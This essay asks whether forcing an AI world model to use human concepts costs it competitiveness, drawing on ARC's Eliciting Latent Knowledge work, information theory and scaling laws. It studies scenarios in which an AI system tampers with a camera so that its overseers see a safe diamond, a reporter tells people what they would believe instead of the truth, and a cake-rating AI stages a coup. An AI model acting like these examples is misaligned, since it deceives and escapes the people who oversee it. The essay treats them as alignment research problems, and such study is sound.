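# Does forcing an AI's world model to use human concepts make it less competitive?

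## What would it mean to make a world model use human concepts?

A world model is the learned part of an AI system that predicts what the system's sensors will pick up next, given what they have picked up so far and what the system does. Developers train it by having it make predictions, scoring the errors with a formula called the loss, and using an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to lower the loss. Enough rounds of this can produce very good predictions. But nobody chooses what the parameters represent, and the loss doesn't favour parameters that represent things a person would recognise.

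People also make predictions using an ontology, a stock of basic concepts such as objects, places, persons and theft. Unrestricted training, in which a model learns from predictive loss alone, may produce an ontology that no human shares. One proposal is to prevent this with a concept restriction, which is a training rule, penalty or piece of architecture that keeps the model's internal variables matched to human concepts. The standard objection is that a rival who trains without a concept restriction will get a better predictor.

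The argument took its present shape around *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how to get a trained predictor to report facts that its predictions depend on but that no camera shows. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

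### The vault and the diamond

Christiano and colleagues use the running example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them instead. The core of the system is a predictor that takes in the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show if the system carried out that sequence. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor. People, or a model that has learned to copy their judgments, rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the sequence with the highest-rated footage.

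Some action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many aren't, and one of those might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture while its predicted footage looks excellent. Extra cameras would help, and the paper recommends installing them, but it seeks a solution that doesn't rely on them. An owner who has to keep adding sensors to guard a diamond against its own security system is already in a bad position, and a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat every sensor.

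The predictor gets the footage right. To forecast correctly that a camera will go on showing a diamond after someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. That is roughly the sense in which it "knows" about the tampering. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* offers no formal definition of knowledge but lists informal signs of it, including that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question and that this tracking is part of why the model's loss is low.

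### Two Bayes nets

The ARC report models the inside of the predictor as a Bayes net, a network of variables where each variable's probabilities depend on its parents (the variables with arrows leading into it).

Here is a small one for the vault. The top node is the action sequence, A. An arrow runs down from it to R, whether a robber gets in. From R, one arrow leads to T, whether someone has tampered with the camera, and another leads to D, whether the diamond is on its pedestal. Arrows from T and D meet at the bottom node, V, what the camera shows. (The authors' own diagram also has a node for the footage already recorded.) The arrows say how to build up the probability of any complete story about the vault:

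P(A, R, T, D, V) = P(A) · P(R | A) · P(T | R) · P(D | R) · P(V | T, D)

An example with invented numbers shows why the net is useful. Suppose that under a certain plan the robber gets in half the time, that a robber who gets in always takes the diamond, and that in 80% of those cases he also rigs the camera to keep showing a diamond. The camera then shows a diamond with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, but when it does, the diamond is really there only about 56% of the time (0.5 / 0.9). Someone who rates the plan by its footage would think it works 90% of the time, when they would want the probability at node D, which represents whether the diamond is really there.

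Running a net forwards is easy, because it only requires drawing a value for each node in turn, from the top down. Working back from an observation to its likely causes can be very hard in a large net. An enormous number of combinations may have produced what the camera shows, so a realistic predictor would have to approximate.

A person could have drawn that net, but the machine's may look nothing like it. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The machine's net instead has a node for every point in space, and each node's value is whatever occupies that point. Translating from the machine's net to the human's is still easy in this case, because one can search the points for the diamond and check which of the human's options covers its location.

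When the variables a model predicts with don't correspond in any such simple way to human concepts, there is an ontology mismatch. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, described a different ontology as "a different vocabulary of basic concepts" in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). A model with a mismatched ontology may still represent the diamond. Both nets predict the same vault, so the working assumption is that some correct translation exists from the predictor's variables to reality and from reality to the human's variables. ARC admits that it can't say precisely what this translation should do in general, or why there must always be one. It proceeds by picking cases where the right answer is clear.

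Christiano and colleagues expect a real trained model to contain a mess of shortcuts, correlations, separate models for separate situations, and perhaps some learning that happens inside the model while it runs, rather than a tidy Bayes net. They keep the simple picture because their research works like a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for a possible world where it fails. One such world is enough to reject the method, however unlikely that world is, so a predictor that works by inference in a Bayes net only has to be possible.

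They add that a messy predictor would probably still do something like Bayes net inference for parts of its work, and that the other simple pictures they tried ran into similar trouble. They doubt that messiness would make honest answers easier to get, though it might delay the problem. As a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work for a messy model of up to a trillion. Karnofsky, who has almost no formal technical education, reported that a rough impression of the nets was enough for him, since they mostly serve to make examples concrete.

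This is a fair defence of the simplification for showing that a method *can* fail. It helps much less with estimating how much a concept restriction would reduce competitiveness. That depends on how far real predictors differ from human concepts and how much of their accuracy comes from the difference, and drawing a Bayes net can't settle either question.

### How the concepts could come apart

The standard example of a mismatch is a machine whose world model is more fine-grained than people's. Humans might describe the world in terms of rigid bodies, fluids and some complicated things they don't fully understand, while the machine's variables describe atoms. Or humans might use today's particle physics while the machine's model uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues like these examples as mental pictures but don't think they are very likely. They also consider them comparatively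 mild. If the predictor were good because it used a deeper physics, ordinary science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up with gradient descent, especially if scientists tracked how the new structures combine to form the old ones. A correct translation would also be relatively easy to identify.

A mismatch can also run the other way, when the machine uses higher-level abstractions that people lack. The authors imagine an AI that makes long-range forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without any variable for what an individual person believes or wants. Its forecasts have implications for individuals, and it should predict well what they will say. But someone who wants to know whether a particular person is safe would have to infer the answer from variables that don't represent individual people.

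The authors worry most about a third possibility, a "messy" mismatch, in which the machine's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts and might not look like abstractions to a person at all. They suggest that the machine might tangle rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world, or use a web of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. Their better evidence comes from large language models, which learn to predict text. In 2021, researchers could recognise some of the structures inside these models but could not make sense of a good deal else. The authors don't claim that this settles the question. They write that these models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet, and that the optimistic stories are plausible too. They are also unsure how much the issue matters, and can't say whether working out the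 correspondence between an unfamiliar net and a human one is 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of their problem.

A model may also keep every familiar node but change what the nodes mean. A variable labeled "diamond" is useful to the vault's owner only if it still tracks the diamond. The report confines this possibility to a footnote, but it matters a great deal for any attempt at restriction. The report treats changing the nodes' meanings as just as bad as throwing the nodes away, and worse if nobody notices.

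### Translating and simulating

The ARC report's first plan for getting an answer out of node D, or whatever the machine has in its place, is to add a reporter. The reporter is a second output branch that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers would train it on episodes that people fully understand. In these episodes, a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people know the right answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly there will keep doing so when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

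But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, a direct translator, converts the values of the predictor's variables into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the action sequence and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer.

For the plan with the rigged camera, a direct translator gives a 56% chance that the diamond is there. Suppose a person who can't follow the plan would put the robber's chances of getting in at 1%, but would agree with the machine about everything else. With that number, the same calculation gives 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8), or a little over 99%, so a human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

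On the training episodes, people's beliefs match the facts, so both reporters give the same answers and receive the same loss. The data therefore don't determine which one gradient descent produces. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) opens with a more everyday example. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, a crude language model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. People do say that about mirrors, so getting better at predicting what people say has made the model's answer to this question less truthful.

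The greater the ontology mismatch between the predictor and humans, the more complicated it is to translate the predictor's variables into human concepts, while simulating a person stays about as complicated as before. So a training method that favours simple reporters could wrongly favour the reporter that simulates a person over the one that translates.

### The proposal

ARC's own attempts to fix this mostly adjust the reporter, penalising it for being complicated, slow, or inconsistent from one case to the next. In the 2022 discussion of the report, Karnofsky suggested addressing the mismatch itself (*All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*). He made a couple of proposals that he called "hand-wavy". The first, "force ontological compatibility", was to add a term to the predictor's loss function that rewards the model for having an ontology compatible with the human one.

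He illustrated it with a deliberately cartoonish scoring rule. People would do "digital neuroscience" on the model, studying its insides as a neuroscientist studies a brain, and the model would score higher the easier their work was and the more they found of interest. A model whose neurons (the small units that make up a neural network) correspond to diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons match nothing familiar. With this score in the training objective, developers could train the model hard without it drifting away from human concepts.

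Karnofsky wrote no formula, but a term of this kind would normally enter the loss as follows, with θ standing for the model's parameters:

minimise L(θ) + λ · C(θ)

L is the predictive loss. C is a penalty that grows as the model's internals become harder to recognise, and λ sets how much weight recognisability gets relative to accuracy. When λ = 0, the penalty has no effect and training is unrestricted.

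Paul Christiano replied to Karnofsky that a lot depends on what kind of term C is. If it rewards interesting-looking neurons, training will produce neurons that look interesting. One would want those neurons to be connected to the computation that makes the predictions, and Christiano knew of no way to define that connection that would work. He granted that the proposal might work if the digital neuroscientists were good enough, but he thought most of the achievement would then be the progress in understanding neural networks, and very little would come from the extra term. He expected that counterexamples would be easy to find for any concrete definition available at the time.

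Together with the footnote about nodes that change their meaning, this suggests that a concept restriction must meet two conditions. The model's variables must track what people take them to track, and the model must actually use those variables to make its predictions. A network with a perfect diamond neuron that plays no part in forecasting the footage satisfies the simplified version of the restriction but does not protect the vault's owner. If a restriction reportedly had little effect on performance, it may not have met both conditions, because a restriction that doesn't change how the model predicts should barely affect performance.

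### Restricting, translating, inspecting

People often confuse concept restriction with translation and inspection. Restriction changes how the predictor learns. If it succeeds, the finished model uses a variable for the diamond that the owner can read directly. Translation accepts whatever ontology gradient descent produces and adds a reporter to put the contents into human terms. Inspection, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability, means studying a finished model to find out how it computes its outputs. In the best case, researchers find a single neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room and can read it without a reporter.

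In practice these aims depend on one another. Karnofsky's cartoon uses inspection to measure restriction, since the digital neuroscientists assign the score. Christiano and colleagues consider inspection and translation very closely related. When a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, a researcher reading the network could invent the structure people hoped to find, just as a trained reporter could. Someone has to decide which of many possible readings is correct, and a full account of how to decide would plausibly solve the reporter's problem too.

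The differences between the three approaches matter for competitiveness, though. Inspection doesn't change the predictor, however much labour it takes. Translation needn't affect the predictor's accuracy either, though the reporter requires resources of its own. Only restriction deliberately limits which predictors can be used.

### Competitive with what?

ARC measures any loss of competitiveness against the "unaligned benchmark", the system a developer would build if it cared only about performance. Formally, the benchmark consists of an architecture M with parameters θ, a loss function ℒ, and an optimisation algorithm that finds the parameters θ* with the lowest loss it can reach. The benchmark may be a system that nobody should want. One example in ARC's report is Cakey, an AI whose training rewards it for delicious cakes, and which eventually stages a coup so that people will have to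 rate all its cakes ten out of ten forever.

Christiano and colleagues call a method competitive if it uses only slightly more computation than training the unaligned benchmark. Ideally, the extra computation also grows more slowly than the benchmark's. Their formal statement of the problem also requires the safer model to run in similar time to the benchmark. When nobody is asking it questions, its loss on the original task must be similar too, so a method that saves training computation by predicting worse doesn't qualify.

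They insist on this because, if opaque systems turn out to be very effective, there may be strong incentives to build them, and someone may deploy one even at significant risk and despite everyone else's best efforts. A safe method that is almost as competitive removes most of that incentive.

The difference is commonly called the alignment tax, a term Karnofsky also uses. It means the extra resources or lost performance that come with making a system safe. A method is competitive if its alignment tax is small. For a concept restriction, the tax would be a higher predictive loss than the benchmark's, or the extra computation needed to bring that loss back down.

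## Why would the restriction make predictions worse?

Gradient descent keeps any change that lowers the loss, even if no one could understand it, whereas people improve their picture of the world through changes they do understand. If the two processes lead to different knowledge, a predictor restricted to human concepts will lack some of what an unrestricted one has learned. Christiano and colleagues arrived at this objection while looking for better data to train the reporter on.

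A human simulator, which is a reporter that gives the answers a human observer would give, passes training as long as people label only episodes they fully understand. One improvement is to have a person run the vault by hand, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the episode herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. An operator who exploited weakness 9 knows that she did, while the observer may check for 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them and conclude that all is well. The human simulator now gives wrong answers in training. A reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses gives correct answers, but it still misses any attack that lies outside human knowledge. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a SmartVault that corrupts memory through a fact about transistors that depends on physics no person understands,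 so no human operator could have planned that attack and labelled it.

The obvious next step is to expand human knowledge. The authors use "doing science" for any ordinary way people revise their picture of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment, and they suppose that AI assistants could speed it up. Several proposals for keeping such assistants honest work roughly by splitting a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. The authors assume for the sake of argument that these proposals succeed. The strategy still fails on a counterexample they call "gradient descent is more efficient than science".

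In the counterexample, the updates gradient descent makes don't correspond to the updates people make when they weigh an argument or run an experiment, so there is no particular reason to expect the two to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. Gradient descent may need much less computation for some kinds of knowledge. Training an assistant that could bring people up to the predictor's level might then take far more computation than training the predictor did. But a competitive method can use only slightly more computation than the unaligned benchmark, so the scientific work has to stop while people still know less than the predictor. A reporter that reasons from the best understanding people have reached will pass every test they can set, but it will miss any tampering that depends on knowledge they lack.

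Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. They find it very plausible that training a more powerful successor would cost significantly less than training a model that can also break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They can imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and nobody understands anything about the networks except that they predict well.

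### From the counterexample to the restriction

In the 2022 discussion of the report, Ajeya Cotra tentatively used this counterexample against Karnofsky's proposal to reward a human-compatible ontology. She wrote that the best Bayes net for making predictions could turn out to be "the super incomprehensible one found by unrestricted gradient descent". A developer who forced compatibility could then end up with a worse predictor and lose out to one who didn't. She allowed that the proposal might work in practice if the predictions were only slightly worse and developers agreed not to build the scarier system, but ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

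Her reply doesn't estimate how much worse the predictions would be. Under ARC's method it didn't need to, because a possible world in which the restriction makes predictions much worse was enough for a counterexample. ARC also ran a contest for proposals, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* required new entries to address every counterexample already posted in the comments.

Karnofsky asked why the same objection didn't rule out everything else ARC was trying, since penalties on the reporter also push a system away from something fast and simple towards something slow and complicated. Mark Xu replied that it matters which component gets slower. ARC hoped that the reporter would need much less compute than the predictor, perhaps 10% as much. If the predictor uses 100 units of compute and the reporter uses 10, doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120, while doubling the predictor's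 raises it from 110 to 210. Xu concluded that a competitive proposal basically can't change how the predictor is trained.

Christiano agreed with his co-authors that the hard case is when the most efficient way of thinking is totally alien to people. He wrote that staying competitive in that case would require showing that a human-comprehensible model can match the performance of any alien model. The only way he saw to argue for this was to define, for any model, a comprehensible counterpart with similar complexity and the same behaviour.

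The AlphaFold comparison supports Cotra's reply less than it might seem to, because it includes the work of explaining a prediction. A concept restriction doesn't require the model to explain anything, only to predict using variables that match human concepts. For example, a network could use the concept of a hydrogen bond without being able to teach chemistry.

A later counterexample applies more directly to the restriction. Christiano and colleagues consider a strategy called imitative generalization, which searches for the change to a person's Bayes net that would let that person, with AI assistants, predict best. This automates the slow work of science. But the best net might not include familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber", and a person who adopted it could predict the footage without being able to say where the diamond was. If so, requiring the familiar nodes would rule out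 the best net and make predictions worse.

### Why the loss can't go down

Part of the objection is a matter of simple mathematics. Let F be the set of all parameter settings a network could have, and R the smaller set of settings that satisfy the concept restriction. With L for predictive loss, as before,

min L(θ) over R ≥ min L(θ) over F

Everything in R is also in F, so the best member of R can't predict better than the best member of F. Similarly, if the restriction enters as a penalty, in the form L(θ) + λ · C(θ), putting more weight λ on recognisability never improves predictive loss under perfect optimisation. Suppose raising λ produced a solution with a lower predictive loss than before. That solution was also available at the old λ, and training didn't select it, so its penalty C must be higher than that of the solution training did select. Raising λ makes a higher C count for more,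 so training still wouldn't select it.

None of this determines the size of the gap, which can be zero. A network usually has many parameter settings that predict about equally well. Even a restriction that excludes nearly everything in F leaves no gap if one of the best settings satisfies it. The inequality also compares the best possible models, while a developer gets the model that training finds with limited data and computation.

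### Four states of a lock

Information theory gives an exact expression for the gap in a simple case. Suppose a predictor must give a probability for an event Y, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit if it gave the outcome 50%, 0.152 bits if it gave 90%, and 3.32 bits if it gave 10%.

Let S be the full state of the world and C the human description of it. C is a function of S, meaning that the state settles which human concept applies, though several states may fall under the same concept. The lowest average loss for a predictor that sees S is the conditional entropy H(Y|S), the uncertainty about Y that remains once S is known. For a predictor that sees only C it is H(Y|C). The difference is

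H(Y|C) − H(Y|S) = I(Y;S|C)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows the human description would learn about Y from the full state. The equation holds because S contains C, so H(Y|S) equals H(Y|S,C), and H(Y|C) − H(Y|S,C) is the definition of I(Y;S|C). The gap is zero exactly when the finer details of the state don't improve the forecast.

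In an invented example, a vault lock has four equally likely states, and Y = 1 means that it jams tonight. People describe the lock only as cold or warm.

| State | Human description | Chance of jamming | Best forecast from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | cold | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | warm | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | warm | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Cold and warm locks both jam half the time, so the best forecast from the human description is always 50%, which gives a loss of 1 bit. A predictor that has access to the state forecasts 90% or 10%, and its average loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.469 bits. The restriction to human concepts therefore adds 0.531 bits to the average loss per forecast.

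With the same two concepts, the amount of loss the restriction adds depends on the jam probabilities. If states 1 to 4 jam with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, "cold" and "warm" predict jams as well as the exact state does, so the restriction adds no loss. With probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.722 bits using the concepts and 0.675 bits using the exact state, a difference of 0.047. The same restriction might therefore add nothing to a model's loss on one forecast and half a bit to its loss on another.

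In the table, the odd-numbered states jam and the even-numbered ones mostly don't. If the difference is whether a certain relay has charge, people who learn this one new concept and check the relay can forecast as well as the machine. The remaining disadvantage is the work of finding the concept and teaching it.

Finding the grouping that matters may be the hard part. There are 7 ways to divide four states into two groups, 524,287 ways to divide twenty, and more than 10²⁹ ways to divide a hundred. Anyone who had seen each state often enough could estimate its chance of jamming and group the states accordingly, without trying every division. But a real system with many sensors may never be in the same state twice, and then finding the grouping takes most of the effort of learning.

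The formula also assumes that the predictor makes perfect use of its information. A description can contain all the relevant information in a form that is nearly useless in practice. For example, the product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them. The formula counts replacing the primes with their product as a loss of zero bits, even though the replacement could make a predictor with limited time far less accurate.

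### Where the cost comes from

In the worst case, no model limited to concepts people can grasp predicts as well as the benchmark. A predictor that can only distinguish cold from warm will stay 0.531 bits per forecast behind one that sees the full state, however much data and computation it gets. Someone in the 2022 discussion asked ARC for a strategy that would definitely work and whose only flaw was that it reduced capabilities too much. ARC answered that one could train the model to predict what people would predict rather than what will happen, and use science and debate to improve the people's predictions. That limits the model to what people can work out. ARC didn't know of any method that reached well beyond human ability and whose only drawback was being very expensive.

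Another possibility is that an equally good comprehensible model exists but takes more computation to find. The developer may end up with an equally good predictor, but a rival could have used the extra computation to train a bigger model. Researchers can express this disadvantage, or a gap in loss, as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more training computation the restricted model needs to match the unrestricted one.

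Some comprehensible models might match the benchmark's accuracy but run more slowly. The delay recurs with every forecast, so it matters a lot for the SmartVault's search over plans. If each forecast takes ten times as long and planning time is fixed, the search can consider only a tenth as many plans. The vault will then often choose a worse plan, even though its predictor is just as accurate.

A restriction can also use up capacity on concepts that don't help. Suppose a very small model of the lock has room for one yes-or-no variable. Unrestricted training will use it for the relay, with a loss of 0.469 bits. If the developer requires it to represent cold or warm instead, the loss is 1 bit, the same as with no variable, because the lock jams half the time overall and the temperature doesn't help forecast jamming. The owner may still have good reasons to want the temperature. If the model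 has room for two variables, it can represent both the relay and the temperature, and the restriction no longer reduces accuracy.

The last example suggests that wasted capacity should matter less as models grow, as long as the list of required concepts doesn't grow too. More computation can also compensate for a harder search or a slower model, but it can't restore information that the permitted concepts leave out.

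### What the counterexample leaves open

Christiano and colleagues call their counterexample plausible and don't claim to have proved it. In a footnote, they accept that someone might undermine it with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn. But they don't see how such an argument would go, or how to prove an opponent wrong who answers "no" whenever someone asks whether people could learn a given feature of the world in a given way.

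That opponent never has to give a reason, so the counterexample's survival is poor evidence of how likely it is. The argument also applies in both directions. It assumes that gradient descent and science acquire knowledge in different ways, and the authors say that either could be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge. Their example of a field where science might keep up was deeper physics, perhaps because a physical theory summarizes a huge number of observations in a few equations that people can learn and pass on, whereas a large set of weak correlations can't be summarized that way.

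A developer without the restriction can also use science. It can give its model the known equations where those work best and use gradient descent to learn the rest. The restricted developer therefore has no advantage in the fields where science is better, and it is at a disadvantage in the others. The objection fails completely only if human concepts are good enough in every field where developers compete. But if the disadvantage is limited to a few unimportant fields, rivals might not bother to exploit it.

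Christiano and colleagues mention another hope, that developers may need gradient descent only for well-scoped pieces of knowledge, such as how transistors behave, and can leave people's understanding of ordinary objects as it was. They set this possibility aside because they are looking for a method that works in the worst case. Someone estimating how much a restriction is *likely* to worsen predictions has no reason to exclude it, and if it holds, the effect may be modest.

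### Concepts people have and concepts they could learn

How much the restriction worsens predictions also depends on what counts as a human concept. People who know only whether the lock is cold or warm lose 0.531 bits per forecast, while people who have learned about the relay lose nothing.

If the restriction allows only the concepts people have now, it seems almost certain to make some predictions worse in the long run. A predictor limited to the physics of 1890 would have had no variable for radioactivity, so it would have had no good way to predict that uranium salts would fog a photographic plate in a dark drawer, as Henri Becquerel found in 1896. Physicists learned the concept within a few years, so a restriction to concepts people *could learn* would have allowed it from the start.

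Christiano and colleagues adopt something close to the more generous reading. They compare the predictor with the best picture of the world that people could come to understand within the computation budget. That picture may go well beyond what anyone understands today. They also note that different people understand different things, and that one could ask each person to label the cases they understand. The "human" Bayes net then informally combines many people's knowledge, so a concept that only cardiologists use would still count.

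Learning a concept after a machine has found it may be much easier than discovering it. The authors imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the program, enough computing power to run it, and a way to turn its output into video. Working out the program's rules from scratch might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the program running, people could look for the parts that correspond to familiar things, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. The authors suggest this might take "a mere few years".

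If they are right, much of the computation needed to find human-comprehensible knowledge could be avoided, because gradient descent would make the discovery and people would only have to learn what it found. But a few years is a long delay for a developer with rivals. Some discoveries may also be too big for one person to learn in a reasonable time, and the authors assume that the person would then work with AI assistants. What people could learn would depend on how much time they have and how good their assistants are.

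If "human concepts" includes every concept that someone could master given unlimited time, the restriction excludes very little and barely worsens predictions, but the vault's owner can't read the model right away. A compromise is to require the familiar variables, with their familiar meanings, and let training add others. Adding a variable can't increase the lowest achievable loss, since the predictor can ignore it. A model of the lock that represents both temperature and relay loses no information, and the owner can read the temperature immediately. But someone still has to find out what the other variable stands for before relying on any forecast that depends on it.

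### When a restriction helps

The inequality compares the best possible model of each kind, so a restricted model can still do better after actual training. This can happen when data are scarce. For example, a learner might have seen each state n times in the version of the lock that jams with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1. An unrestricted learner estimates each state's chance of jamming from that state's observations alone. A restricted learner uses one average for both cold states and another for both warm ones. Its averages are off by 0.1 for each state even with perfect data, but each average uses twice as many observations.

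With n observations per state, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities is 0.15/n for the unrestricted learner and 0.01 + 0.075/n for the restricted one. With four observations per state, the restricted learner has the smaller error, about 0.029 compared with 0.0375. The errors become equal between seven and eight observations. With forty, the unrestricted learner's error is under 0.004, while the restricted learner's is still about 0.012. Concepts that are only roughly right can therefore predict better than a more flexible model when observations are few, and concepts that are exactly right can keep that advantage for longer.

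Imitative generalization uses human judgment in a gentler way. Besides rewarding accurate predictions, it penalises changes to a person's Bayes net that the person considers improbable. Christiano and colleagues say that the aim is to combine the efficiency of gradient descent with something closer to the human prior, meaning people's sense of what is likely before they see the data. One way to write the search is to choose the change z that minimises

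−Σ log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) − log₂ P(z)

The sum is the total loss over all observations for a person who has adopted z, where yᵢ is the outcome that followed situation xᵢ. The last term is the penalty, and P(z) is how probable the person found the change beforehand. If people give the idea that the relay matters one chance in a million, the penalty is about 20 bits. In the original version of the lock, the relay reduces the loss by 0.531 bits per observation, so on average the total reduction exceeds the penalty after 38 observations. The prior makes people unlikely to adopt odd ideas on little evidence, but its influence shrinks as evidence accumulates. A strict restriction to cold and warm would exclude the relay even after a million observations.

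A concept restriction can therefore produce better predictions than unrestricted training. Outperforming the unaligned benchmark is harder, because a developer who cares only about performance can use human concepts wherever they improve predictions. That developer would average the cold states at four observations and stop averaging them at eight, while a developer who adopted the restriction for safety has to keep it in both cases.

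## How can the cost be measured?

A developer can train one model with a concept restriction and one without it, then compare their losses, but a difference of, say, 0.03 means little by itself. It is more informative when converted to a compute multiplier. Researchers can calculate the multiplier by fitting a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its training computation, to a series of training runs of different sizes.

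A common version, which Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) use for language models in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, amounts to

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. E is the floor, the loss that no amount of computation removes, because even a perfect predictor can't always guess the next word of a text. The rest, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as C grows. Doubling the computation cuts reducible loss by 3.4% if α is 0.05 and by 9.9% if α is 0.15.

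Suppose, as an illustration, that a restriction makes reducible loss 5% higher at every level of computation. To match a rival who spends C, the restricted developer must spend k times as much, where

1.05 · A · (kC)^(−α) = A · C^(−α), so k = 1.05^(1/α)

This k is the compute multiplier, which is about 2.65 for α = 0.05 and 1.38 for α = 0.15. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so making up even a small deficit takes a lot more computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 for small modern language models and cite others from 0.092 to 0.154. In that range, making up the 5% deficit takes between 1.37 and 1.70 times the computation.

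The effect of a 5% increase in loss depends greatly on whether it is 5% of the reducible loss or of the total. Gundlach and colleagues use a floor of 1.9 nats for their web text (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If reducible loss is 0.6 nats, the total is 2.5, and a 5% increase in the reducible part adds 0.03 nats, or 1.2% of the total. With α = 0.05, offsetting that increase takes 2.65 times the computation. If the total loss were 5% higher, the multiplier would be about 44.

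Researchers can calculate the multiplier without the formula within the range of models they have trained. Chen and colleagues take the loss that a standard model reached, find the two runs of the other design with losses on either side of it, and interpolate between them. Researchers need the formula to estimate the multiplier for a model far larger than any in the experiment, which is usually the multiplier of interest for concept restrictions.

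### How the cost changes with scale

A restriction can affect A, α or E, and the multiplier behaves differently in each case. The table gives invented examples in which the unrestricted model always has α = 0.05 and starts with a reducible loss of 0.6 nats.

| Effect of the restriction | Multiplier at the start | After 1,000 times more computation | After 1,000,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss 5% higher | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
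| Exponent 0.049 instead of 0.050 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Floor 0.02 nats higher | 1.97 | 2.62 | 3.96 |

A penalty is easiest to plan for when it is the same factor at every scale, because a small experiment then gives the same answer as a large one. Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared models that run the same layers twice with models that have a separate copy of the layers for each pass. The penalty for sharing layers was a factor of 1.08 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.06 at 10^20 FLOP.

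If one design has a smaller exponent than another, the multiplier keeps growing with scale, so small experiments understate it. In the same study, a standard model needed 1.30 times as much computation as one that gains layers partway through training at 10^18 FLOP, and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. On a second dataset, the projected figure is 2.7 times at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger difference between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an exponent of 0.093, and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with an exponent of 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

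These performance gaps come from differences in architecture, and none of the experiments restricted a model's concepts. But the experiments show that both patterns occur in practice, and that a developer who tested the LSTM only at small scale would have underestimated how far behind it would fall at larger scale.

A higher floor is the worst case, because eventually no amount of computation makes up the difference. If the floor rises by δ while A and α stay the same, and the unrestricted model's reducible loss is r, the multiplier is

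k = (r / (r − δ))^(1/α)

As r falls towards δ, k grows without limit. When r is below δ, the restricted model can't match the competing model. An example is a predictor whose only information is whether the vault's lock is cold or warm.

The point of no return may be close or extremely far away. In the table's example, the rival would have to increase its computation by a factor of more than 10^29 to reach it. But if α were 0.15 and the floor 0.2 nats higher, the multiplier would start at about 15 and become infinite after the rival had increased its computation about 1,500-fold.

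### How much the fits can settle

Over the range that is practical to test, a slightly higher floor and a slightly smaller exponent look much alike, since both show up as a slowly rising multiplier. The usual way of comparing models makes the two harder to tell apart. Chen and colleagues estimate the floor from the standard transformer and use that value for every other design. The reasoning, as Gundlach and colleagues give it, is that the floor reflects the unpredictability of the data and so should be the same for all models.

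Fitting both curves with a shared floor is sensible when every model could in principle learn anything in the data. A strict concept restriction may break that assumption, because the restricted model's floor also includes whatever the permitted concepts leave out. A shared floor rules out the worst outcome, a higher floor for the restricted model, before anyone looks at the data.

Letting each model have its own floor avoids this, but the data often aren't enough to estimate the floor precisely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that a layer of labelled concepts adds only a small, fixed offset, but the intervals on its fitted floors are very wide. An error in the floor also distorts the exponent, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. For example, suppose a curve has an exponent α of 0.15 and a floor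 of 1.9. Near the point where the reducible loss is 0.6, a fit with no floor would give an exponent of about 0.036.

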